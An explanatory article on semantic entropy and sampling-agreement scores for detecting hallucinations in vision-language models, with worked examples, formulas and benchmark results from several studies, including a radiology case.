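# Semantic entropy and sampling agreement for visual question answering and image captioning

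## How repeated answers become an uncertainty score

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers differ in meaning when someone asks it the same question several times. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it for text-only models, as a way to guess which answers are wrong without looking anything up. Researchers have since applied it to vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. Suppose someone shows such a model a photograph and asks ten times what the woman in it is carrying. Ten answers with the same meaning are some reason to believe the model, while answers that name four different objects are a reason to check. Researchers disagree about how well the method works with images. Some use it unchanged, while others also alter the picture slightly between repeats because they think a fixed picture produces too little variation.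 A more basic doubt is that agreement cannot expose an error the model makes every time.

### From a picture to a spread of answers

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on the subject, divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. In a common design the encoder cuts the picture into small squares (16 by 16 pixels, say) and turns each square into a list of numbers. The connecting part converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The language model takes in the visual tokens along with the tokens of the question, a token being a word or a piece of one, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It selects one, appends it and computes again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities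 along the way. In the notation of *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models cheaper to run,

$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $F^v$ stands for the visual tokens, $F^t$ for the tokens of the question, and $y_j$ for the $j$-th of the $L$ tokens in the answer $Y$. Strictly speaking, then, the model has no single answer to a question about a picture. It has a probability for every possible answer, and what the user sees is usually one draw from that distribution.

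Temperature controls how varied the draws are. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "pouch" a probability of 0.70, "bag" 0.20 and "pocket" 0.10. At temperature 0.5 the same scores yield 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at 1.5 they yield 0.59, 0.25 and 0.16. Near zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time, so repeating the question is pointless. Researchers therefore work with samples, which are answers the model draws at random at a temperature above zero. How much the samples disagree depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses, which may explain why two papers report different entropies for similar models.

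Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed a free-form version, in which people may ask anything and the answer is in ordinary language, and collected about 0.76 million questions on 0.25 million images. For years, most systems picked their answers from a list of the most frequent ones in the training data, as the survey *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) explains. Such a list makes uncertainty fairly simple to measure, since each entry is a separate option with its own probability. Models that write free text can phrase the same answer in dozens of ways, and most of the methods below are meant to handle that. Captioning is the task of describing an image without a question to limit what the description covers, and a caption can be as long as a paragraph.

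In both tasks, a hallucination is generated content that the image contradicts or does not support. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on one kind, the confabulation, which is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Semantic entropy detects confabulations, and it detects other hallucinations only to the extent that they also vary arbitrarily.

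### The calculation, step by step

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when ten outcomes are equally likely.

Entropy computed directly over strings of text counts differences in phrasing as uncertainty about the answer. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over these strings is 0.94 nats, the same as for a model that splits its probability in those proportions between Paris, Rome and London, even though the first model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before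 computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33 nats.

The procedure starts by drawing N samples, usually ten, from one model on one input. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 and saw no significant gain beyond ten. A low sampling temperature reveals few alternative answers, while a high one produces nonsense. In Kuhn and colleagues' trials, the score separated right answers from wrong ones best at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage that the question was about, and the accuracy of the grouping by meaning fell to 61%, from over 92% at lower temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, with a filter that removes very unlikely tokens, and found the method not particularly sensitive to such details. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best guess, and marked that answer right or wrong.

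The method next groups the answers by meaning. It treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, where one statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. The question has to be included with the answers, because "Paris" makes a claim only when it answers a question, such as what the capital of France is. The entailment judge is itself a language model. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small model specially trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 and instructed it to give one of the same three labels.

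The first sample forms the first meaning cluster. The algorithm then compares each further sample, in both directions, with one member of every existing cluster. If both verdicts are "entailment", the sample joins that cluster, and if it matches no cluster, it starts a new one. Comparing with one member per cluster is enough only if sameness of meaning is transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). In practice, a judge's verdicts are only roughly transitive, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but say it caused no noticeable trouble. They labelled 300 cases by hand from each of two question sets and found that their judge was right about 93% of the time on trivia questions and about 95% on questions about a given passage.

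What remains is to find the probability of each cluster and take the entropy. In the likelihood form, the probability of a cluster $C_i$ is the sum of the model's own probabilities for the answers $s$ in it, rescaled so that the clusters add up to one:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{k} \sum_{s \in C_k} P(s \mid x)}, \qquad SE(x) \approx -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

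Here $x$ is the input, which for a vision-language model is the image and the question together. A long answer has a low probability simply because that probability is a product of more factors, so Farquhar and colleagues replace the product with an average per token. They admit that this correction has little theoretical justification.

Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities. The discrete form manages without them, by counting. If $n_i$ of the $N$ samples fall into cluster $i$, then

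$$SE_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\log\frac{n_i}{N}$$

This treats every sample as equally probable, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well as the likelihood form.

### "What is she carrying?"

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, illustrate their work with a picture for which a model can answer "pouch", "bag" or "pocket". Take those words with invented counts. Asked "What is she carrying?" ten times, a model answers "pouch" five times, "a small pouch" twice, "bag" twice and "pocket" once. The discrete entropy depends entirely on what the judge decides to merge:

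| What the judge merges | Cluster sizes | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (entropy over strings) | 5, 2, 2, 1 | 1.22 |
| "pouch" and "a small pouch" | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| "bag" as well | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| All four answers | 10 | 0 |

The maximum entropy, for ten answers with ten meanings, would be 2.30. The strict rule does not produce the grouping most people would choose, which has an entropy of 0.80. A small pouch is a pouch, but a pouch need not be small, so entailment holds in only one direction and a literal-minded judge keeps the two answers separate. Farquhar and colleagues use a looser rule for longer text, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. That rule merges "pouch" with "a small pouch". But a pouch is also a kind of bag, so the rule may well merge "pouch" with "bag" too, which would lower the entropy to 0.33.

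In an example from Ta and colleagues, the correct answer for an ambiguous image is "bag", and "pouch" counts as a mistake. If the judge treats the two words as synonyms, it removes the disagreement that might have exposed the mistake. An overly strict judge causes false alarms by treating differences in phrasing as disagreement.

The likelihood form gives a slightly different figure for the same samples. If the model's own probabilities for the four strings are 0.45, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, the three clusters get 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05. Dividing by their total of 0.80 gives 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, with an entropy of 0.78 (ignoring the correction for length). The formula also changed between the two founding papers. The 2023 estimator averages the negative logarithms of the cluster probabilities with equal weight for each cluster, so a cluster with one answer counts as much as one with seven. For shares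 of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives 1.42, while the 2024 formula gives 0.80. Later work generally follows the 2024 version.

Ten samples are few for estimating entropy, though *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, confirms that about ten is typical. A meaning with a true probability of 5% is missing from ten samples about 60% of the time, and missing meanings add nothing to the sum. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared discrete entropies at several sample sizes with a likelihood-based estimate from 100 samples, which they used as a proxy for the true value. They found that the usual number of samples gives too low an entropy on average. Their correction comes from ecology, where the number of species seen only once in a survey helps estimate how many were missed. In the pouch example,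 one meaning, "pocket", appeared once in ten samples, and the simplest version of the correction raises the estimated number of meanings from 3 to about 3.3.

Each additional sample requires a full run of the model, and the number of comparisons between answers can grow with the square of the number of samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) presents an estimator that needs fewer samples. It starts from a prior belief about the likely spread of meanings and stops sampling early on easy questions. It matched the detection quality of the original method with 59% of the samples.

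### Agreement scores

The agreement score, a simpler relative of semantic entropy, is the share of samples that match a chosen answer or support a given claim. In the example, "pouch" has an agreement score of 0.7 if "a small pouch" counts as a match. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) developed this approach for longer text. The model writes its main answer at temperature 0 and then 20 further versions at temperature 1. Each sentence in the main answer gets a score equal to the share of the 20 versions that fail to support it. A sentence supported by 14 of them scores 0.3, which is an agreement of 0.7. The method doesn't need access to probabilities, and it can Rate one sentence in a passage well and the next badly. Semantic entropy needs extra steps to do the same, because two paragraphs hardly ever have exactly the same meaning.

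Entropy usually falls as agreement rises, but two sets of answers can have the same agreement and different entropies. If ten answers form clusters of 7 and 3, the leading answer has an agreement of 0.7 and the entropy is 0.61. If they form clusters of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the agreement is still 0.7 but the entropy is 0.94. Each question also has a single entropy, while agreement is calculated separately for each answer. If the user sees the answer "bag", its agreement is only 0.2, but the semantic entropy is 0.80, the same as if the user had seen "pouch".

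### Does the score pick out the wrong answers?

The standard test of an uncertainty score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). McCabe and colleagues describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. (The definition in *Semantic Uncertainty* swaps right and wrong.) A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

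Suppose a model answers questions about six photographs. Its three wrong answers have semantic entropies of 1.22, 0.80 and 0, and its three right answers have 0.33, 0 and 0. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives nine pairs. The wrong answers at 1.22 and 0.80 score higher than all three right answers, so six pairs are in the correct order. The wrong answer at 0 scores lower than the right answer at 0.33 and ties with the other two, and each tie counts as half. The total is seven out of nine, or 0.78.

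AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies. Doubling every entropy would leave it unchanged, so it cannot be used to decide which entropy is too high to accept. A system that declines doubtful questions also needs a cut-off, so Farquhar and colleagues also report how accurate a model is on the questions that remain after it has refused the most uncertain ones. Over 30 combinations of text models and question sets, their semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The entailment judge accounts for the gap between 0.691 and 0.790, which is large enough to explain why so much later work keeps the judge in some form.

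### The assumption underneath

These methods assume that a model's answers will vary when it has not learned the correct one. *SelfCheckGPT* proposes that facts a model has learned should recur across samples, while invented ones should diverge. There is decent evidence that this often holds for text. With ten samples per question, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 distinct meanings on trivia questions that their model got wrong and 1.89 on those it got right. The difference was smaller on questions about a given passage, with 1.77 for wrong answers and 1.27 for right ones.

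*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests a stronger version of the assumption, that the level of agreement matches the rate of success. Answers with 70% agreement, for example, should be right about 70% of the time. Language models that have only been pretrained come close to this, including quite small ones. The further training that turns a model into an assistant can break the match, and so can letting the model reason step by step before it answers. The mismatch matters less for error detection, because the AUROC depends only on whether answers are ranked in the right order. The 0.790 above comes entirely from models that were trained further to be assistants.

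A high score does not prove that an answer is wrong, either. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch date of a television service, where some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The judge put them in separate clusters, and the method flagged a correct answer. Questions with several right answers cause the same problem. A model asked what is on a crowded desk may correctly name the lamp in one sample, the mug in another and the keyboard in a third.

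A low score does not guarantee that an answer is right. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024). If a model calls a bag a pouch in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as if the object were a pouch.

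## The view that the text method works on images as it stands

The simplest way to apply semantic entropy to images is to use the text method unchanged. The experimenter gives a vision-language model the same picture and question ten times, groups the answers as if they had come from a text-only model, and computes the entropy.

The argument for using the text method unchanged is that the image and the question feed into a single probability distribution over answers. If the object in the photograph is too dark to make out, "bag" and "pouch" may both get a sizeable probability, and ten samples will probably include both. Much the same happens if the picture is clear but the model doesn't distinguish well between bags and pouches. In both cases the uncertainty affects the distribution, so a method that measures its spread can detect the uncertainty without identifying the cause. The discrete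 form also works on closed commercial models.

Another reason to leave the image unaltered is that blurring a scan may remove the detail the question is about, and the answers may then disagree because of the blur. In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about medical images, where changing the image or the wording of the question can remove something clinically important.

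### Twelve models, six sets of questions

If this view is right, plain sampling should separate wrong answers from right ones on many kinds of visual question. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used three sizes from each of four generations: InternVL2 (2, 8 and 26 billion parameters), InternVL3.5 (2, 8 and 38 billion), Qwen2-VL (2, 7 and 72 billion) and Qwen3-VL (2, 8 and 32 billion).

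The questions came from five benchmarks, one of which was used twice, making six sets. The three short-answer sets were ScienceQA (2,017 questions) and MMMU (825), which are multiple choice, and MM-Vet (218), which asks for a concise answer in free text. FSVQA supplied 200 questions for one-sentence answers. The two long-answer sets were LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 open-ended tasks, and a second run of MM-Vet with an instruction to answer in detail.

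For each question, the model gave one answer at temperature 0.1, to represent what a user would see, and ten samples at temperature 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, judged entailment, and the likelihood-based form of semantic entropy was used. GPT-4o then labelled the low-temperature answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. This label is crude for long answers, because a single false detail can make the whole answer wrong, and an omission counts the same as an invented detail.

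The table gives AUROC averaged over the twelve models. The last three rows are yardsticks from other families of method.

| Method | Model runs per question | Short | Sentence | Long | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Highest token entropy in one extra answer at temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
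| Probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its own answer | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Confidence the model states as a percentage | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The method carries over to images. With no adaptation, it averages 0.71, which is well above guessing. This is below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for text, but the models, questions and labels all differ, so the two averages are hard to compare. The method's lead over the baselines has clearly changed. In the text experiments, semantic entropy beat asking the model about its own answer by about 0.09, but here the two are level.

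The two runs of MM-Vet are the best evidence for grouping by meaning. They use the same questions and pictures, and the models' accuracy is nearly the same (55.4% for concise answers, 54.6% for detailed ones), so only the length of the answer differs. Token entropy's score falls from 0.74 to 0.57 with the longer answers, because most of the words in a long answer have little bearing on whether it is correct, while semantic entropy's score goes from 0.71 to 0.72. In a smaller comparison, Seifi and colleagues found that neither blurring the image nor doubling the number of samples to 20 raised the AUROC by more than about 0.01.

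The strict clustering rule may explain the low score on sentence-length answers. Ten samples on FSVQA fell into 5.24 clusters on average, although the models answered 69% of the questions correctly. Many of those clusters probably contain the same answer with some detail added or left out, which the rule separates, just as it separates "pouch" from "a small pouch".

### A graph in place of clusters

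Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed for text in 2024, avoids this problem. It uses the same samples and the same judge's verdicts, but does not have to decide whether two answers belong together. Each answer is a point in a graph. Two answers get a link of weight 2 if each entails the other, weight 1 if only one entails the other, and no link if neither does.

The spread of this graph then takes the place of the spread over clusters. Let $L$ be the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each answer's total link weight on the diagonal and the individual weights, with a minus sign, everywhere else. The method computes

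$$K = \frac{e^{-tL}}{\operatorname{tr}(e^{-tL})}, \qquad \mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. There are as many of them as there are answers, none is negative and they add up to one, so they can stand in for probabilities in the entropy formula. (Physicists know this quantity as the von Neumann entropy.) The number $t$ controls how strongly a link pulls two answers together, and Seifi and colleagues set it to 0.3. Ten answers without a single link have an entropy of 2.30, as before. Ten identical answers have 0.15, since the links never merge them completely.

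In the pouch example, the strict rule splits the ten answers into clusters of 5, 2, 2 and 1, with a discrete entropy of 1.22, although a small pouch is a pouch and a pouch is a bag. If the answers had been "pouch" five times, "umbrella" twice, "phone" twice and "dog lead" once, the cluster sizes and entropy would be the same, even though those answers show much more uncertainty about what is in the picture. Kernel language entropy distinguishes the two sets, giving 1.20 for the first and 1.84 for the second.

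Kernel language entropy also gained most where answers can partially entail one another. On the concise version of MM-Vet, where ten samples spread over 5.62 clusters on average, it reached an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. It showed no gain on multiple choice, where partial entailment doesn't arise. It scored 0.78 against 0.79 on ScienceQA, and both methods scored 0.68 on MMMU. The graph may not account for all of the gain on MM-Vet, because semantic entropy in this study also weights the clusters by the model's own probabilities, while kernel language entropy ignores those probabilities.

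The improvement from 0.71 to 0.74 over all six sets supports the view that images don't require a new method. Kernel language entropy came from work on text and doesn't alter the image, and it had the best average AUROC of any single method in the study, including two that do alter the image.

### What multiple choice takes away

When a model has to reply with an option number, there are no paraphrases to merge, so Seifi and colleagues skipped the judge on these questions and treated each option as a cluster. Semantic entropy then becomes the ordinary entropy over the options, as Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025) also point out in *FESTA*, a paper on a rival method.

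Sampled answers vary little on multiple-choice questions. On ScienceQA, which has two to four options per question, ten samples fell into 1.42 clusters on average, and on MMMU, with up to nine options, into 2.28. The free-text sets all averaged more than five. Since every question has at least one cluster, the ScienceQA average means that all ten samples chose the same option on at least 58% of its questions. Those questions all have zero entropy, so the method can't rank them against each other.

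The sampling settings contribute to this. At each step the software kept only as many of the most likely tokens as it needed to reach a total probability of 0.9. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.9 or more, only that option is left, and every sample will be the same however many are drawn. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar filter for text, where it mostly removes nonsense, but on a multiple-choice question it can remove the model's second choice.

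Despite the collapse, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 on ScienceQA, higher than on MMMU, MM-Vet or FSVQA. The models answered 84.9% of the questions correctly, so most of the unanimous answers were right, and any disagreement was a useful sign of a wrong answer.

Bhattacharya and colleagues got worse results on two sets of two-option questions about the relative positions of objects. They tested Gemma-3, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-2.5-VL, Phi-4 and Pixtral on 143 questions from BLINK and 100 from VSR. The entropy over sampled options had an average AUROC of 0.68 on BLINK and 0.58 on VSR. On BLINK it ranged from 0.53 for Gemma-3, which is close to guessing, to 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-VL. They attribute the poor scores mainly to wrong answers that the models gave with little variation.

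Removing the answer options restores some of the signal. When Seifi and colleagues gave the models the ScienceQA and MMMU questions without options, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.74 to 0.80 and that of kernel language entropy from 0.73 to 0.81. The questions were also much harder for the models in this form, and accuracy fell from 65% to 36%.

### Larger models, and how many questions are left

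Sampling does not get better at finding errors as models grow. The AUROC of kernel language entropy, averaged over the four generations, stayed between 0.73 and 0.75 at every size. The AUROC of asking the model about its own answer rose from 0.66 at 2 billion parameters to 0.71 at 7 or 8 billion and 0.75 at 26 billion and above.

On long answers, this reverses the order of the methods. In the four largest models, self-evaluation reached 0.76, kernel language entropy 0.72 and semantic entropy 0.70. This weakens the case for sampling, because grouping by meaning had its clearest advantage over token entropy on long answers. Self-evaluation also takes two runs of the model, while sampling takes eleven, and it needs no judge, which can add up to 90 calls to a second model for ten samples. With only four models in each size group, the trend may partly reflect which models were studied. If the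 trend continues, though, the extra computation for sampling will be hard to justify in the largest models.

Seifi and colleagues also measured what share of questions a model can answer if at most 20% of its answers may be wrong. When semantic entropy was used to choose which questions to refuse, the models could answer 47% of the questions with short answers, 44% of those with sentence-length answers and 30% of those with long ones.

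Part of the shortfall comes from the models' own inaccuracy. With a perfect uncertainty score, a model could give all its right answers, plus wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the total, so the most it could answer is its accuracy divided by 0.8. That maximum is 78%, 86% and 70% for the three answer lengths. On long answers, semantic entropy reaches 30% and kernel language entropy 33%, against a possible 70%. Allowing one error in five is already generous, and Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method they tested is ready for safety-critical use.

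### Radiology questions on two commercial models

The radiology study is an example of refusing questions. In its final version, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) applied discrete semantic entropy to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models whose internals they couldn't see. They used 706 image-question pairs. Of these, 500 came from the VQA-Med 2019 benchmark, split equally among questions about the type of scan, the plane of the image, the organ and the abnormality. The other 206 pairs used clinical images that needed a diagnosis.

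Each model answered every question 15 times at temperature 1 and then judged which of its own answers entailed each other. One more answer, at temperature 0.1, counted as the model's reply. A medical student marked the replies, and two radiologists decided the doubtful cases.

The stricter of the two cut-offs rejected every question with an entropy above 0.3, which is 0.69 nats because the study uses base-10 logarithms. This is less strict than it sounds, since a question still passes when nine samples give one answer and six give another (entropy 0.29). The counts below are derived from the published accuracies.

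| At a cut-off of 0.3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 706 questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions still answered | 334 | 499 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 76.3% | 68.3% (printed as 63.8%) |
| Wrong answers refused | 262 | 161 |
| Right answers refused | 110 | 46 |
| Wrong answers that got through | 79 | 158 |

The paper gives GPT-4.1's accuracy after filtering as 63.8%, which can't be right. The same table lists a gain of 13.5 points over 54.8%, which makes 68.3%, and the results for the two datasets add up to 341 correct answers out of 499, which is also 68.3%. The 3 and the 8 seem to have been swapped.

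GPT-4o's accuracy rose sharply, from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it left more than half of the questions unanswered, including 110 that it would have got right. GPT-4.1 is only three points more accurate than GPT-4o, but its answers vary less, so with the same cut-off it answers many more questions and makes twice as many errors. A cut-off that suits one model clearly can't be assumed to suit its successor, and Wienholt and colleagues used versions from May 2024 and April 2025, well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

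In the 2025 preprint, Wienholt and colleagues also put the procedure's cost for GPT-4o at about $0.72 per question, of which $0.61 went on comparing the 15 answers with one another. The procedure takes about six seconds if all the calls run in parallel, twice as long as a single answer.

The headline figures overstate how well the filter spots individual errors. GPT-4o got 82% of questions about scan type right and 14% of those about abnormalities. The filter let it answer 114 of the 125 scan-type questions and 11 of the 125 abnormality questions, which alone raises the average. If the filter had refused the same number of questions in each category at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 69% for GPT-4o and about 64% for GPT-4.1. So roughly 70% of the gain in both models comes from refusing the hard categories, and the rest from telling right answers from wrong ones within a category.

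A much simpler rule does about as well. Answering only the questions about scan type, plane and organ, with no sampling, would have kept 375 questions, with an accuracy of 74% for GPT-4o and 80% for GPT-4.1. However, this rule requires knowing in advance which categories are hard, and semantic entropy has some advantage because it could be used to identify them without any labels.

Filtering was least useful on the questions for which a radiologist might want help. GPT-4o still answered 11 abnormality questions and got four right. GPT-4.1 answered 31 and got three right, a lower rate than before filtering. On the 206 clinical images, GPT-4o answered only 29, and its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 48.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Wienholt and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that a radiologist should verify any answer before acting on it.

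### When the model reasons first

Many vision-language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) examined how this affects uncertainty scores. They measured agreement as the share of ten samples that match the most common answer, but didn't compute semantic entropy. They tested Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and Qwen3-VL at 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with and without an instruction to think step by step.

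Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which tracks how fast the error rate falls as one discards the least certain answers. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. These are the ratios for the agreement score with Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Questions | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 0.345 | 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level multiple choice) | 0.107 | 0.434 |
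| OK-VQA (general knowledge about a picture) | 0.436 | 0.478 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cats and dogs) | 0.525 | 0.264 |

In all four models, agreement became a better guide on the first three sets and a worse one on the pet set. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that its developers had trained to reason showed the same pattern, with 0.767 on MathVista and 0.223 on the pet set.

The figure of 0.107 looks like another case of the multiple-choice collapse. Without reasoning, the model answers with a single letter, so ten samples have little room to differ. With reasoning, it works through the problem separately in each sample, and if it doesn't know how to solve the problem, it can make different mistakes and arrive at different letters. Recognising a breed takes hardly any working out, and if the model misperceives the animal, its reasoning is likely to elaborate on the mistake. That would explain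 why the pets are the exception. They are also the purest test of vision among the four sets, so the gains on the other three may reflect reasoning more than vision.

Scores that use the probability of the answer's tokens got worse in most cases. On MathVista, the ratio for the plain probability of the answer fell from 0.432 to 0.219 with Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's reasoning usually contains the answer already, so the final answer gets a high probability whether or not it is right. To check this explanation, Welch and colleagues took OK-VQA answers that appeared in the model's reasoning, masked every mention of them in that reasoning and recomputed their probabilities. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

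Discrete semantic entropy should behave much like the agreement score here, because for short answers both depend on the same counts. The likelihood form probably wouldn't get much worse either. If every answer has a probability close to one given its own reasoning, weighting the samples by probability is nearly the same as counting them.

Sampling takes far more compute when the model reasons before it answers. On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model wrote about 1,370 tokens of reasoning for an answer of one or two tokens, so ten samples take nearly 14,000 tokens per question.

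## The view that the image must be varied as well

Ta and colleagues argue that uncertainty about what is in the picture often doesn't show up in the distribution over answers. The case for using the text method unchanged assumes that uncertainty from any source does. Temperature adds randomness only to the choice of words. The visual encoder turns the same picture into the same visual tokens every time, so all ten samples start from a single reading of the image. If that reading is wrong but clear-cut, the word probabilities will be clear-cut too, and the samples will agree.

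Suppose a model receives a dim photograph of a bag and gives "pouch" a probability of 0.95 and "bag" 0.05. The entropy is 0.20 nats, and ten samples will all be "pouch" about 60% of the time. Now suppose someone makes many copies of the photograph, each with a little random grain, and on half of them the two probabilities are the other way round. Each copy still has an entropy of 0.20 by itself, but the answers pooled from all the copies split evenly between the two words, which gives 0.69. In symbols, if $v_\xi$ is the image with noise $\xi$, $q$ the question and $A$ the answer,

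$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\xi\, p(A \mid v_\xi, q)\big) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\, H\big(p(A \mid v_\xi, q)\big) + I(A;\xi)$$

The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the noise, which measures how much the answer depends on the noise. It is never negative, and sampling from one fixed image cannot detect it.

### Sharp readings behind wrong answers

To see whether this happens in practice, Ta and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-VL's errors on VILP, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows the picture when the question's wording suggests a different answer. VILP has 300 easy images and two adversarial variants of each. They kept only the adversarial variants that the model answered incorrectly, where a good uncertainty score should be high.

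They also needed to know how clear-cut the model's reading of each picture was, whatever it then answered. For this they used the logit lens, a technique for reading a language model's internal states as words, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described in 2020. In its last step, a language model multiplies its internal state by a matrix $W$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the results are the scores for the next token. Nobody normally reads out a word at the positions of the visual tokens, but the multiplication works there as well. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the final-layer state of the $i$-th of $n$ visual tokens, the visual entropy is

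$$H_{\text{vis}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\tilde z_i(k)\log \tilde z_i(k), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{z}}_i = \operatorname{softmax}(W\mathbf{v}_i)$$

A visual token that decodes to "pouch" with near certainty adds almost nothing to this average, while one that decodes to a hundred equally likely words adds $4.6/n$ nats.

Ta and colleagues compared the fifth of the errors with the lowest visual entropy to the fifth with the highest. Plain semantic entropy should be high for wrong answers, but it was high only in the group with high visual entropy. When they sampled answers from noisy copies of the images, semantic entropy in the group with low visual entropy rose by an average of 0.16 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.09 for Gemma 3. On a second benchmark, of misleading pictures that invite memorised answers, the increases were 0.08 and 0.09. All the increases were statistically significant except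 Gemma 3's on the second benchmark (p = 0.11).

These increases are modest. A rise of 0.16 nats is about what would result if half of the questions went from ten identical answers to nine that agree and one that differs. The analysis also covers only wrong answers. If noise raises the entropy of right answers by as much, it does not improve the ranking that AUROC measures.

Visual entropy is also a rough measure. It averages over the whole image, so a confident reading of the sofa counts as much as a confident reading of the pouch. In a model that processes the image before the question, the visual tokens can't reflect what the question is about. Because VILP is meant to expose language priors, some of these errors may come from those priors rather than from a misreading of the image. Adding noise to the image may not help with such errors, since it can only change answers that depend on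 the image.

### Blurring the image and rewording the question

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, had already tried to get more variation out of a model by changing its input. Their method varies the image and the question together. The model first answers the original question at temperature 0.1, and this is the answer under test. The method then makes five altered versions of the input:

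$$(I_i, T_i) = \big(\phi_{\text{vis}}(I, r_i),\; \phi_{\text{text}}(T, \tau_i)\big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,5$$

Here $\phi_{\text{vis}}$ blurs the image $I$ with radius $r_i$, from 0.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2. A small text model, $\phi_{\text{text}}$, rewords the question $T$ at temperature $\tau_i$, from 0.1 to 0.5. The radius and temperature increase together, so blurrier images are paired with more freely reworded questions. The vision-language model answers each pair of blurred image and reworded question once, at a higher temperature than before. The uncertainty is the discrete semantic entropy of the five answers.

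An answer counts as a hallucination if this entropy is above 1. Five answers can produce only seven different entropies, and with natural logarithms the threshold falls between those of a 3–1–1 split (0.95) and a 2–2–1 split (1.05). So the rule flags an answer when no single meaning is shared by a majority of the five.

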